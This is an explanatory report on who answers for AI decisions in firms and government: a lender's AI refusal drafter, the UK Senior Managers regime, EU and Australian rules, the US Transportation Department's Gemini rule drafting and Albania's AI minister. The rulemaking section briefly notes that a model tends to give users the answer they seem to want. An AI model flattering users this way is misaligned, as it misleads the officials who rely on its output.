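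A better interview question comes from the experiment. The auditor can ask each officer to divide 100 points of accountability for a recent refusal, without showing them the responsibility matrix. The lender's chart lists only the officer as accountable for an individual application, so an officer who gives 27 points to the drafter understands the job differently from the chart.

The auditor should also find out what staff expect to happen when someone disagrees with the AI. Lee and colleagues classified a system as a "manager" if workers had to justify departing from its output, and as an "assistant" if overriding it was a normal part of the job. That distinction describes the AI's influence better than a job title does, because a drafter listed as a tool on the chart could still be a manager in this sense.

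### Naming an owner without giving officers an excuse

Wiles and colleagues recommend giving every AI agent an explicitly accountable human owner, setting minimum standards for reviewing high-stakes decisions, and ensuring that requests for another review add to careful checking instead of replacing it. They don't oppose putting AI on an org chart, but Kropp told Rogelberg that companies that do so should be aware of the change in behavior and manage it.

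The experiment didn't test these remedies, but it suggests that naming an owner may not be enough. ALEX-3 already had a human supervisor, the manager doing the review. Yet in companies with AI on their org charts, managers checked ALEX-3's work less than they checked the AI tool's.

At the lender, naming an owner for the drafter could even make matters worse. The model owner maintains the drafter, but the credit officer decides on each application. If the chart shows only that the model owner "owns" the drafter, an officer may assume that a bad refusal is the model owner's problem. The lender should state that the officer is responsible for each refusal and the model owner for the drafter's overall error rate. An agent that several teams share needs even more care. *Working with Agentic `Teammates'* describes overlapping chains of command, which a single line on a chart would hide.

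SmarterArticles raises a different objection, that the named owner may become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports that pairing an employee with AI can lead others to see that employee as the main person responsible, even when this is unfair. A manager can feel less responsible for an AI system's work while others hold the manager more responsible for it, so the two findings are compatible. An owner therefore needs the authority to change or suspend the agent and the time to supervise it.

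By contrast, Fuller (2026), in *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, recommends treating agents more like employees, with defined roles, clear boundaries and regular evaluation. Much of this advice is compatible with the experiment, since a company can define an agent's tasks and test its work without giving it a name or a place on the org chart.

Review standards should make it harder to pass on a file unread. The lender could require officers to compare the draft with the bank statements and write down what they are unsure about before they refer a refusal to a senior colleague. The senior colleague would then have a specific question to answer. The lender shouldn't penalize officers for asking, because that might discourage those who have found a real problem.

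The lender could also test the label's effect. It would plant errors in some drafts, as an insurer could do to test its doctors, and randomly attribute half of those drafts to "Alex" and half to "drafting software". To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 37% to 30% in the share of errors found, it would need about 700 planted errors under each label, and more if a few officers reviewed all of them. A lender too small for that could attribute all its drafts to "drafting software". Presenting AI as an employee did not make managers in the experiment keener to adopt it, so the lender would probably lose little by dropping the name.

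## The UK's Senior Managers regime: one named person per area of a financial firm

Wiles and colleagues advise companies to give every AI agent an accountable human owner. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime already requires British banks, insurers and other financial firms to name the people who answer for their business. It took effect in 2016, when public confidence in financial regulation was still low after the financial crisis. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) describes the regime's purpose as reducing harm to consumers and making markets and firms sounder "by upholding individual accountability".

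The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how firms treat their customers. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers. The UK has no AI law comparable to the EU's (Ropes & Gray, 2026), and the FCA has said "we are not going to introduce new regulations for AI". The rules that make a senior manager answerable for a team of analysts therefore also cover an AI system that drafts loan refusals.

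### How the regime assigns responsibility

A senior manager holds one of the roles that the regulators list, such as chief executive, chief risk officer or head of operations. A firm generally needs a regulator's approval before appointing one. Each senior manager has a Statement of Responsibilities, which sets out what that person answers for. Larger firms must also keep a responsibilities map, which shows how the statements fit together and who reports to whom, and must assign each part of the business to a senior manager with overall responsibility for it. Smaller firms are exempt from both requirements.

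If the invented lender were a large British firm, its map might divide the AI drafter like this:

| Senior manager | Statement of Responsibilities | Part of the drafter it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Head of lending | Loan decisions and treatment of applicants | Refusal threshold, one-click queue, quality of refusals |
| Chief operations officer | Technology and suppliers | Vendor contract, new model versions, the means to switch the drafter off |
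| Chief risk officer | Risk controls | Independent tests of the drafter |

The credit officer, the credit manager and the model owner probably wouldn't be senior managers, so the regime adds a layer above the lender's responsibility matrix.

Senior managers aren't liable for everything that goes wrong in their area. Under the "duty of responsibility", a regulator that wants to penalize one has to establish three things:

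- The firm broke a regulatory requirement.
- The manager was responsible at the time for the activity in which this happened.
- The manager didn't take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach or stop it.

The regulator must prove that a manager failed to take reasonable steps. Parliament originally legislated to make managers prove that they had taken them, but dropped this requirement before it took effect.

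Regulators can also use their conduct rules, which, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, require senior managers to take reasonable steps to ensure that their area is effectively controlled and complies with regulation. In its guidance on these rules, the FCA stresses "personal culpability", which depends on whether the manager acted deliberately or fell below a reasonable standard.

### The fine on TSB's chief information officer

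In April 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the British bank TSB, £81,620 under one of these conduct rules. Five years earlier, TSB had moved its customers' accounts to a new computer platform. The data arrived safely, but the platform failed almost at once, affecting every branch and a large share of TSB's 5.2 million customers. The bank didn't return to normal until December 2018.

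SABIS, which built and ran the platform, belonged to TSB's Spanish parent, Sabadell, and relied on dozens of subcontractors. According to the PRA, Abarca did not make sure that TSB formally reassessed SABIS's ability to do the work as the project went on, or that TSB had enough evidence that SABIS was ready to operate the platform.

The PRA criticized how Abarca supervised a supplier, not how well he understood its code. A manager who can't see inside an AI model can still take comparable steps:

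| Weakness at TSB | Comparable step for the loan drafter |
|---|---|
| Didn't properly reassess the supplier during the project | Test the vendor's model again after every update |
| Had too little evidence that the supplier was ready | Run the lender's own past cases through a new version before using it |
| Depended on the supplier's subcontractors | Find out which company provides the underlying model and who can change it |

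The case doesn't establish how much evidence would have been enough. Abarca settled, which cut his £116,600 fine by 30%, so no tribunal examined the standard. TSB's failure was also obvious within hours, whereas a drafter that wrongly refuses one applicant in twenty could run for months before anyone noticed. Reasonable steps for the head of lending would therefore have to include looking for errors that nobody has reported.

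The regulators had already fined TSB £48.65 million, about 600 times the executive's fine. After the crash in Tempe, prosecutors charged the operator and not Uber, whereas the regulators penalized both TSB and the executive, who had the power to demand more from the supplier. If regulators apply the regime this way, it works against moral crumple zones.

### Does AI need its own named manager?

The FCA and the PRA told the Treasury Committee, a group of MPs who oversee financial policy, that firms don't need a new senior manager role for AI. Addleshaw Goddard expect attention to fall mainly on the chief operations role, which usually includes technology, but doubt that a head of lending or insurance claims could escape responsibility by pointing to colleagues in technology or risk, because customers' outcomes are part of that person's own job.

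In the regulators' 2024 survey of AI in UK finance, 84% of firms had someone accountable for their overall approach to AI. For individual uses of AI, 72% named their executive leadership as accountable, but most firms listed three or more accountable people or bodies. That can be reasonable if each answers for a different part of the system, but making them all accountable for the same part breaks Smith and Erwin's rule that each row of a chart has exactly one A (accountable).

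Only 34% of the firms in the survey said they completely understood the AI they used, while 46% said they understood it partially, largely because they used other companies' models. The regulators run the survey every two years, according to Latham & Watkins' *The AI Revolution*, so these figures predate much of the spread of AI agents. The problem with suppliers has continued. MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026) reports that the FCA concluded from discussions with about 140 firms during 2025 that firms find it a "challenge" to judge whether their suppliers' AI fits their own risk frameworks.

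A dedicated AI manager could help by understanding the whole system, and US federal agencies already have chief AI officers. But other executives might then treat every bad refusal as the AI manager's problem, just as the lender's officers might blame the model owner. The AI manager would also have no authority over lending policy, which determines the threshold. It would be simpler for the lender to list each AI system in the statements of the executives who already control its parts, and to record which of them can suspend it.

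### From the January report to the April reforms

In its report of January 20, 2026, the Treasury Committee concluded that the regulators weren't doing enough about the risks of AI. It asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and how much assurance senior managers need about AI that could harm customers. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the committee heard that some senior managers struggled to assess opaque AI tools and that fear of personal liability might be holding back adoption. A week later, *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers* (Davidson, 2026) reported that lawyers were also calling on the FCA to close gaps that could leave managers liable for AI failings.

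The regulators' replies appeared on April 16. Regulation Tomorrow reports that the Bank of England rejected the committee's description of its approach as "wait and see", and that the FCA pointed to its 2024 explanation of how existing rules apply to AI. The Treasury agreed that firms already have to manage these risks.

In the same month, the Treasury and the regulators set out changes to the regime itself, with the joint aim of halving its administrative burden. None of the Treasury's main proposals concerns AI, but some would affect the records that an auditor relies on:

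- For some senior roles, a firm could assess a candidate itself and notify the regulator, instead of waiting for approval. The person appointed would have the same duties as any other senior manager.
- The detailed provisions on Statements of Responsibilities would move from statute to the regulators' own rules.
- The Certification Regime, under which firms certify every year that certain staff below senior managers are fit for their jobs, would also leave the statute book.

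These changes need an act of Parliament. In October, the FCA proposed that firms notify it of appointments to some roles instead of seeking its approval. Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* reports lawyers' warnings about the proposal.

Firms complained to the Treasury that they have to update statements for minor changes, such as a temporary delegation or interim cover. Several suggested keeping internal records of these instead. That would save work, but the records would need exact dates. If a deputy approves the threshold of 620 while the lender's head of lending is away for two months, an auditor must be able to find out who was in charge on the day of the approval.

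### The Mills Review

On July 6, the FCA published a review by Sheldon Mills of how AI could change consumer finance by 2030 and beyond. The review left the Senior Managers regime unchanged. Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* quotes its finding that "the overall regulatory framework remains sound". According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, no participating firm argued for changing the accountability model, although firms wanted clearer guidance on how to comply. The Bank of England's *FS2/23* reports a similar view among respondents to a 2022 discussion paper, who considered existing governance and the Senior Managers regime sufficient for AI. Firms' agreement is only modest evidence that the rules work, because firms rarely ask for stricter ones.

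Mills describes a scale of autonomy on which people move from using AI as a tool to approving its proposals and then to observing its results. The lender's officer is already an "approver". According to Freshfields' *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026), the review expects this shift to strain the regime. As AI decisions become harder to trace and models change over time, the regulator may find it harder to identify who was responsible in practice. Senior managers may also find it harder to exercise "meaningful human control" and to prove that they did. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the statements would still identify who has formal authority, but the regulator might not find anyone with real authority.

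Mills also doubts that adding a human reviewer is a safeguard in itself. Reviewers need the right information and the ability to question the AI's output. Firms should decide where they need human approval, what the reviewer should see and how to record a challenge. An officer who sees only the summary page and the drafted refusal would probably not meet this standard. But the review was addressed to the FCA's board and did not change any rules.

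### The FCA's October examples and November page

On October 19, the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good practice and areas for improvement drawn from its supervision, talks with firms and AI testing programs. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) reports that the examples cover the treatment of customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, and are meant to help firms apply existing rules. The FCA also warned of "overreliance" on AI providers, according to O'Hanlon's *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (2026). TSB's IT failure in 2018 raised a similar concern about reliance on a supplier.

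On November 24, the FCA followed with *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a page of expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Its main point about accountability, as summarized in Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026), is that firms and their senior managers keep their regulatory obligations when the firm uses AI agents. The FCA added that AI could "blur the boundary between regulated and unregulated activity".

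The regulators' position is clear on who answers for AI but much less clear on what that person has to do:

| Issue | The regulators' position | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers for an AI agent | The firm and its senior managers | Which manager, if several areas depend on the same agent |
| A dedicated AI manager | Not required | Who should understand the system as a whole |
| What managers must do | Take reasonable steps, as with any other activity | How much testing is enough for a model they can't inspect |
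| Errors in a vendor's model | The firm stays accountable | What to do if the vendor won't share enough information |

A vendor that isn't a regulated financial firm has no senior managers under the regime, even if its model largely determines which loans a bank refuses. The Treasury can designate important technology suppliers as "critical third parties", and it expected to make its first decisions in 2026. Regulators could then stop a designated supplier that breaks their rules from serving UK firms, but a small lender would still have little power over its vendor.

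### Can a manager answer for a system nobody can inspect?

Critics argue that managers have to answer for systems they can't examine, without knowing what the regulator will expect. BCLP lawyer David Rundle (2026) complains that the October examples do little to clarify this. The regulators reply that the existing rules are flexible enough. The FCA told the Treasury Committee that its approach remains technology-neutral and focused on outcomes, according to BCLP's *AI regulation in financial services*.

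Addleshaw Goddard describe a hard case in which a senior manager introduces an AI tool that tested well and made decisions much faster in a pilot. Advisers have warned that the tool may sometimes behave unexpectedly, and the manager's firm has imperfect safeguards. The average decision time falls from a month to two days. For 95% of customers the result is the same as before, but for the other 5% the tool fails badly and causes serious harm. Addleshaw Goddard see strong arguments that the manager isn't personally culpable, but they call the matter arguable.

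The answer should depend partly on what the pilot measured, because speed is not evidence that decisions are right. If staff had checked the results for 200 randomly chosen customers, a 5% failure rate would have produced about ten failures, and the chance of seeing none would have been 0.95²⁰⁰, or about one in 28,500. With only 20 customers, that chance would have been 36%. A manager who relied on a pilot that small, or who looked only at speed, would have a weaker defense.

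The duty also covers stopping a breach that has already begun. If a model fails in 5% of cases and staff check 50 random cases a month, they have a 92% chance of seeing at least one failure in the first month (1 − 0.95⁵⁰), provided they recognize it. So a manager can supervise a model fairly well without understanding how it works inside. Sampling is less reliable if the failures are concentrated in a small group, such as self-employed applicants, or if the vendor changes the model between checks.

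This mostly supports the regulators' view that the "reasonable steps" standard can cover AI. But the critics are right that managers need to know roughly what failure rate and how much checking a regulator would accept. Otherwise they may find out only when the FCA penalizes someone, which could happen soon if Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* is correct.

### Australia and the EU

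Australia's Financial Accountability Regime is a close relative of the British one. It has applied to banks since March 2024 and to insurers and pension funds since March 2025. The EU AI Act takes a different approach and assigns people to individual AI systems:

| | UK | Australia | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Senior managers, most of whom need a regulator's approval | "Accountable persons", whom firms register with the regulators | People whom a company assigns to oversee a high-risk AI system |
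| Main standard | Reasonable steps | Reasonable steps, honesty, and due skill, care and diligence | Competence, training, authority and support |
| Possible consequence for the individual | Fine or ban | Disqualification or loss of deferred bonus | None specific to the overseer |

Like the UK, Australia has no separate role for AI. The closest is the executive responsible for information management and technology. Australian firms must generally hold back part of an accountable person's bonus for at least four years and reduce it if that person fails in their duties. The delay suits AI systems whose errors take a long time to surface.

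Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies that build high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for the tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. Under Article 26(2), a company that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. For credit assessment, these duties and the act's logging duties begin on December 2, 2027.

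An EU lender could assign oversight to its credit officer, while a British lender would name an executive. Each approach would help to fill a gap in the other. Even with a well-informed head of lending, the British lender could give its officers only one minute per file. The EU lender could train its officers well without making any executive personally answerable for the threshold. Article 26(2) directly covers skill and power, and Article 14 covers information, but neither expressly guarantees enough time, which was the fourth thing the operator in Tempe needed.

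### Does naming people change what they do?

Mills suggests that personal accountability could restrain firms that pursue "growth at all costs" in a race to adopt AI. A firm might treat fines as a business expense, but an executive would find it harder to treat a personal penalty that way. In HM Treasury's consultation, several firms reported that the UK's individual accountability rules deter candidates from abroad, particularly the US, which is some indirect evidence that executives take the risk seriously.

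In the PRA's 2020 evaluation of the regime, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime was having a positive effect on individual behavior. This is weak evidence, because the firms were answering their own regulator and nobody compared them with similar firms outside the regime. Britain had also tightened its rules on bankers' pay and banks' capital after the crisis, which could have improved behavior.

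The regime's paperwork has a worse record. After ten years, HM Treasury concluded that several of the regime's statutory requirements do not further improve governance or conduct. Several respondents said the annual certificate for staff below senior managers is a formality that adds little to what firms already record. When a firm renews the certificate for thousands of people every year, the renewal can become as routine as the loan officer's click.

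Psychologists have better evidence on when accountability works. In a 1999 review of experiments, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that accountability makes people think more carefully only if they know before they form an opinion that they will have to explain themselves. The audience also needs to be well informed, have no known preference and care about how people reached the decision. If people already know what the audience wants to hear, they tend to go along with it.

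In a 2000 study by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students performed simulated flight tasks with a computer aid that was sometimes wrong. Those held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer mistakes from over-relying on the aid. A laboratory task is very different from running a bank, but the result suggests that what managers are accountable for matters as much as whether they are named. Cigna's monthly scorecard, for example, measured how fast its doctors cleared their cases. A head of lending who has to explain every quarter how the firm checked its refusals, and how many were wrong, has more reason to look for errors than one who expects questions only after a scandal.

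## The US Department of Transportation: when AI drafts the rules

In January 2026, ProPublica reported, based on department records and interviews with six staff members, that the US Department of Transportation (DOT) planned to draft rules with Google's AI model Gemini. A single DOT rule can bind every airline, railroad or pipeline company in the country. A senior official would still sign each rule.

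### A draft in 20 minutes

In December 2025, more than 100 DOT employees, including senior lawyers and rule writers, attended a demonstration of Gemini. One of them recalled the presenter saying Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. Staff would do the rest, including catching any false statements. The presenter took a topic from the audience and typed keywords into Gemini, which produced something like a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document that sets out a planned rule. One employee noticed that the rule's legal text seemed to be missing.

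Writing a complex rule can take months or years. Gregory Zerzan, DOT's general counsel, wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, according to notes from a meeting in January. He said it shouldn't take more than 20 minutes to get a draft out of Gemini, and added: "We don't even need a very good rule on XYZ. We want good enough."

Staff objected that rule writers need to know the subject, the statutes and the case law, and that mistakes could cause injuries or deaths. Mike Horton, a former acting chief AI officer at DOT, compared Gemini to a high school intern. The department had also lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees in a year, including more than 100 attorneys, which left fewer people to check the drafts. *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026) argued that the plan would let the model decide.

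DOT didn't reply to ProPublica. In an AI policy dated August 26, the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) requires "a qualified and responsible employee" to review and validate AI results used for a final action document. The policy doesn't specify what the employee must look at or how long the review should take. The published copy gives the effective date as "July XX, 2026".

DOT had already used AI to draft one rule for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), according to a staff member briefed on it. The rule was unpublished in January, and ProPublica didn't identify it, so outsiders can't tell whether it has since taken effect. Other agencies seem more interested in using AI to handle public comments. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* summarizes a Bloomberg Law report that several agencies, including the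 Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, are using or testing AI for this.

### From draft to signature

A major rule usually passes through these steps:

| Step | Where AI text can enter | Who checks it | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a rule to write or repeal | Lists of candidates | Policy staff | The agency's stated reason |
| Drafting | The rule and its preamble, which explains it | Rule writers and lawyers | The published proposal |
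| White House review | Edits to the draft | Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) | The draft that OIRA received and the changes it asked for |
| Public comment | Summaries of the comments | Rule writers | The comments |
| Final drafting | Replies to comments | Rule writers, lawyers and OIRA | The final rule and the replies |
| Signature | None | The secretary or an agency head | A name and a date |

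Since 1993, an executive order has required agencies to identify the changes OIRA asked for in a major rule. A reader can find out which passages the White House changed, but not which ones Gemini wrote. A post on Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, argues that the law doesn't clearly require agencies to disclose every use of AI. But if a commenter asks for disclosure, the agency probably owes a reasoned response.

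Much of the evidence may not last long, because DOT automatically destroys prompts and outputs after seven days. Employees must move anything that counts as a federal record into an official system before then. The National Archives issued new guidance on what counts, *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, which Graham (2026) covered in August in *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*. Under the guidance, prompts that staff save and circulate are probably records, but preliminary drafts that nobody circulates may not be. Agencies can destroy some "intermediary" records once the next version exists.

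Suppose an FAA rule writer asks Gemini how often airlines should inspect a certain part. The current rule requires an inspection every 100 flight hours, and Gemini proposes 150. The writer pastes the proposal into a department document and improves the wording. Two weeks later, nobody can tell from the document whether an engineer or Gemini chose 150 hours. If the writer had saved the prompt and response with the draft, an auditor could find out.

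In October 2025, the National Student Legal Defense Network sued the Department of Education to find out whether the department had used AI to review and answer public comments, as the group suspects. According to Mintz (2025), the complaint alleges that the government didn't respond to requests for records.

### Reasons and public comments

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 generally requires agencies to publish a proposed rule, accept comments on it and explain the final version. Courts can strike down a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". DOT lost on these grounds in the Supreme Court's 1983 *State Farm* decision, after it dropped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars because it expected carmakers to install belts that people could easily detach. It lost partly because it had never considered requiring airbags alone. A draft from Gemini could also omit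 an obvious alternative, and someone who only proofreads it is unlikely to notice.

An agency must also answer significant comments, roughly those that raise a point that could change the rule. Agencies have long had help with this work. Jones and Ünel point out in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?* that contractors already read comments for agencies.

In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), Ascher, a lawyer at the policy group Governing for Impact, compares language models to junior employees whose work needs real review. He would let agencies use the models to research a question, improve prose or argue against a proposal. But he thinks an agency shouldn't use AI for a task if checking the result takes as much effort as doing the work. He isn't sure that summaries of public comments pass this test.

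A rough calculation supports his doubts. Suppose 5,000 people comment on a proposal, 40 of the comments are significant, and the AI summary misses four of those. If staff read 200 comments at random, they have about a 15% chance of finding any of the four. For a 95% chance, they would have to read more than half the comments. Random samples work well for finding common errors in loan refusals, but here the errors are rare and a court can reject the rule over a single one.

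Ascher suggests testing the tool on comments from past rulemakings, which staff have already analyzed. Suppose an old set contains 40 significant comments. If the tool misses 10% of such comments, its chance of finding all 40 is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%, so the test would very probably expose the problem. The test could overstate the tool's accuracy if the model's training data included the agency's published replies.

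He also wants reviewers to see the prompts, because a model tends to give users the answer they seem to want. At DOT, the prompts from the first week of a 30-day project would be gone before OIRA received the draft, unless someone had saved them. He argues that agencies should produce no more AI text than their staff can check.

The advocacy group Public Citizen opposes any use of AI in rulemaking. Skerry (2026), in *Don't Believe the Hype*, argues on its behalf that checking an AI-written record, including for omissions, would probably take longer than having experts write it. This objection weakens as models become more accurate. Skerry's other main objection, which doesn't depend on accuracy, is that people should make the value judgments that rules involve, such as how much money an airline should have to spend to prevent one more injury.

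### "The one who decides must hear"

In 1933, the Secretary of Agriculture capped the fees that firms charged to sell livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The firms complained that he had neither heard nor read the evidence and had relied on his staff. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court held that the "full hearing" the law required meant that "the one who decides must hear". Assistants could collect, sift and analyze the evidence, but the official who made the decision had to consider it.

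When the case went back for trial, the secretary, Henry Wallace, testified that he had read parts of the bulky record to get the gist, read the firms' briefs and talked to his staff. He had adopted the findings his staff prepared, with a few changes. The Supreme Court threw out the order in 1938 because the firms had not had a fair chance to answer the government's claims, but it declined to examine how closely Wallace had studied the evidence. In 1941, it added that nobody should have questioned him about this.

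The *Morgan* decisions therefore impose a duty that outsiders can rarely check. Courts limit such checks because, if every company that disliked a rule could question the official who signed it, officials would have little time for anything else and might become less willing to discuss doubts with their staff. Courts also presume that officials do their jobs properly, and they can usually judge a rule by its published reasons and the evidence on file.

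There are exceptions. In *Overton Park* (1971), about DOT's approval of a highway through a Memphis park, the Supreme Court allowed such questioning after "a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior". It also said that questioning might be the only option if an agency had made no formal findings. In 2019, the court rejected the government's reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence suggested that the reason was contrived.

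The original *Morgan* ruling may not help opponents of an AI-drafted rule much, because it concerned a law that required a full hearing on particular fees, while ordinary rulemaking requires only notice and comment. In 1974, a federal appeals court refused to let challengers question a new head of the Food and Drug Administration who had signed complicated rules about two weeks after taking office.

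Skerry cites an argument by lawyers at Governing for Impact that the Administrative Procedure Act requires substantive human involvement, and concludes that DOT's plan would probably fail in court. That seems plausible if nobody at DOT made the choices in a rule. But a challenger would need evidence of how the department wrote the rule, and the department may have lawfully destroyed the prompts. A secretary who signed 300 pages without reading them would probably be safe if the published reasons were good. Gemini can write those reasons whether or not anyone has thought about them, and Skerry quotes Tara Aida's warning that the law may be mistaken in treating "the written word as a proxy for intellectual engagement".

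### Chief AI officers

US agencies name people who are responsible for AI. In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, which requires each agency to appoint a chief AI officer and manage the risks of "high-impact" AI, according to AGORA's summary, *Memo 25-21* (2025). Agencies must also publish an inventory of their AI uses at least once a year, according to the Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory* (2026). The memorandum still appeared to be in force in October 2026, when the U.S. Department of Transportation (DOT) cited it as a requirement in its *DOT Consolidated Super Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026). DOT now calls AI "super intelligence" in the inventory.

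For high-impact uses, the memorandum requires agencies to test the system before using it, assess its likely effects and monitor it afterwards. They must also train the people who operate it, provide human oversight, offer a way to appeal where appropriate, and ask users and the public for feedback. A chief AI officer can waive these practices for a particular use by explaining in writing why following them would increase risk or seriously obstruct the agency's work. Some agencies have given the officer broader powers. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security's officer can now waive any requirement in the department's AI policy, including a ban on a particular use.

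At DOT, a division that wants a waiver from the department's own policy needs a "compelling business reason". The chief AI officer must justify a refusal in writing but doesn't have to justify an approval, so refusing takes more work. The high-risk protocol in Allegheny County also makes one answer take more work than the other.

The same officer promotes the value of AI, manages spending on it, approves new uses outside the FAA and audits the policy every year. Fama and Jensen would assign proposing and monitoring to different people. Three people at the December demonstration believed the enthusiastic presenter was DOT's acting chief AI officer, who declined to comment. Unlike a British senior manager, the officer answers mainly for how the department uses AI, and the official who signs a rule remains responsible for its contents.

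OMB's inventory of April 14, 2026 lists 3,611 uses of AI at 56 agencies, up from 1,757 a year earlier, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). About half were in use or in pilots. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that the growth probably came from both better reporting and new uses, and she also cited NASA.

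AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) counts 445 high-impact uses, about one in eight. Agencies decided that another 110 uses were not high-impact, although they belonged to categories that normally are. Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (2026) criticizes agencies for applying the label inconsistently and usually describing a use in a single sentence. Such an inventory can show that a drafting tool exists, but not which rules agencies used it to help write.

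### Is drafting a rule "high-impact"?

DOT's policy, following M-25-21, defines AI as high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as health, safety or critical infrastructure. Most transportation safety rules have such an effect, so whether using Gemini to draft them counts as high-impact depends on how much of the decision is based on what Gemini wrote.

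The share of a rule's text that AI wrote, which DOT's presenter emphasized, is a poor guide to whether the AI's output is a principal basis for the rule. In the example of the aircraft part, suppose engineers have already chosen 150 hours based on crash and maintenance data, and Gemini writes only the preamble. Its output is then probably not a principal basis, even if it wrote 90% of the words. But if Gemini proposes 150 hours and the writer accepts the number without any analysis, its output clearly is a principal basis, even if a person rewrites every sentence.

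Many cases will fall in between. If Gemini drafts the preamble first, that draft can shape the reasons officials later believe they had. Ascher quotes Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, as saying, "If you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking."

The test is also narrower than those in Colorado's new law and the EU court's SCHUFA ruling, because an output could meet both of those without being a principal basis for the decision. Agencies have some reason to read "principal basis" narrowly, since the label brings extra work. *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (Alder, 2026) reports that the government's personnel office thinks AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the category.

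DOT could reduce the uncertainty by treating a drafting project as high-impact whenever staff ask AI to propose a requirement, a threshold or an exemption. It would then have to keep those prompts for as long as the rest of the rulemaking file.

### Albania's AI minister

DOT would let AI draft rules but still have an official sign them. On September 11, 2025, Albanian Prime Minister Edi Rama presented an AI system as minister for public procurement, although a politician remained legally responsible. The system, Diella, appears as a woman in traditional dress. Rama promised that public tenders would become "100% free of corruption".

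Diella had already been the assistant on the government's online portal since January 2025, helping people find services and obtain official documents. Albania's National Agency for Information Society developed it with Microsoft. Rama said that decisions on tenders would move to Diella step by step, so it received the title before taking on the work.

The president's decree made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, Diella, so he is legally answerable for what it does, much as a credit officer is for a drafted refusal. The opposition Democratic Party called the appointment unconstitutional and said it would go to the Constitutional Court. Its members protested loudly when a video of Diella addressed parliament on September 18.

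The people who write the tender criteria or maintain the software can be bribed, even if the software can't. In December 2025, anti-corruption prosecutors had the head of the agency that built Diella and her deputy placed under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. If Diella ever ranks bids, an auditor would need to know who can change its instructions, which bids it leaves out and whether anyone can overrule it. The auditor couldn't work out any of this from the decree's statement that Rama is responsible.

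## Code and peer review: counting what begins with AI

At the US Department of Transportation, a presenter told staff that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of decisions across the whole economy to detect whether people are gradually losing influence over it. They would track "the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI systems" and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. They don't define a major decision or explain how to establish that AI primarily made it. Software companies have measured AI's share of code, and scientific conferences have measured its share of peer reviews. Both faced the same questions of definition.

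### What goes into the share

The basic formula is simple:

share = AI-originated decisions / all decisions

Someone still has to settle what counts as one decision. An officer's single click on 40 drafts could be one decision or 40.

The choice of denominator can matter even more. If an AI system holds back 900 of 1,000 applicants and a recruiter decides on the other 100 without AI help, the AI-originated share is 0% of the recruiter's decisions but 90% of all decisions about applicants.

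As with the aircraft inspection rule, a decision counts as AI-originated if AI proposed it, regardless of who wrote the text. If a loan officer decides to refuse a loan and then has AI write the letter, the decision is human-originated. If the officer instead asks a chatbot whether to refuse, the resulting refusal is AI-originated, even though the officer types and signs the letter.

Decisions also differ in importance. Suppose a company makes 950 small decisions a year, such as refunds, and 50 large ones, such as closing a branch. If 80% of the small decisions and 20% of the large ones begin with AI, the share by count is

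(0.80 × 950 + 0.20 × 50) / 1,000 = 770 / 1,000 = 77%

If a large decision weighs 100 times as much as a small one, the share is

(760 + 10 × 100) / (950 + 50 × 100) = 1,760 / 5,950 ≈ 30%

A weight of 10 gives 59% and a weight of 1,000 gives 21%. The company could therefore report almost any share between 20% and 77% by choosing the weight. It should publish the shares for small and large decisions separately, whatever combined figure it prefers.

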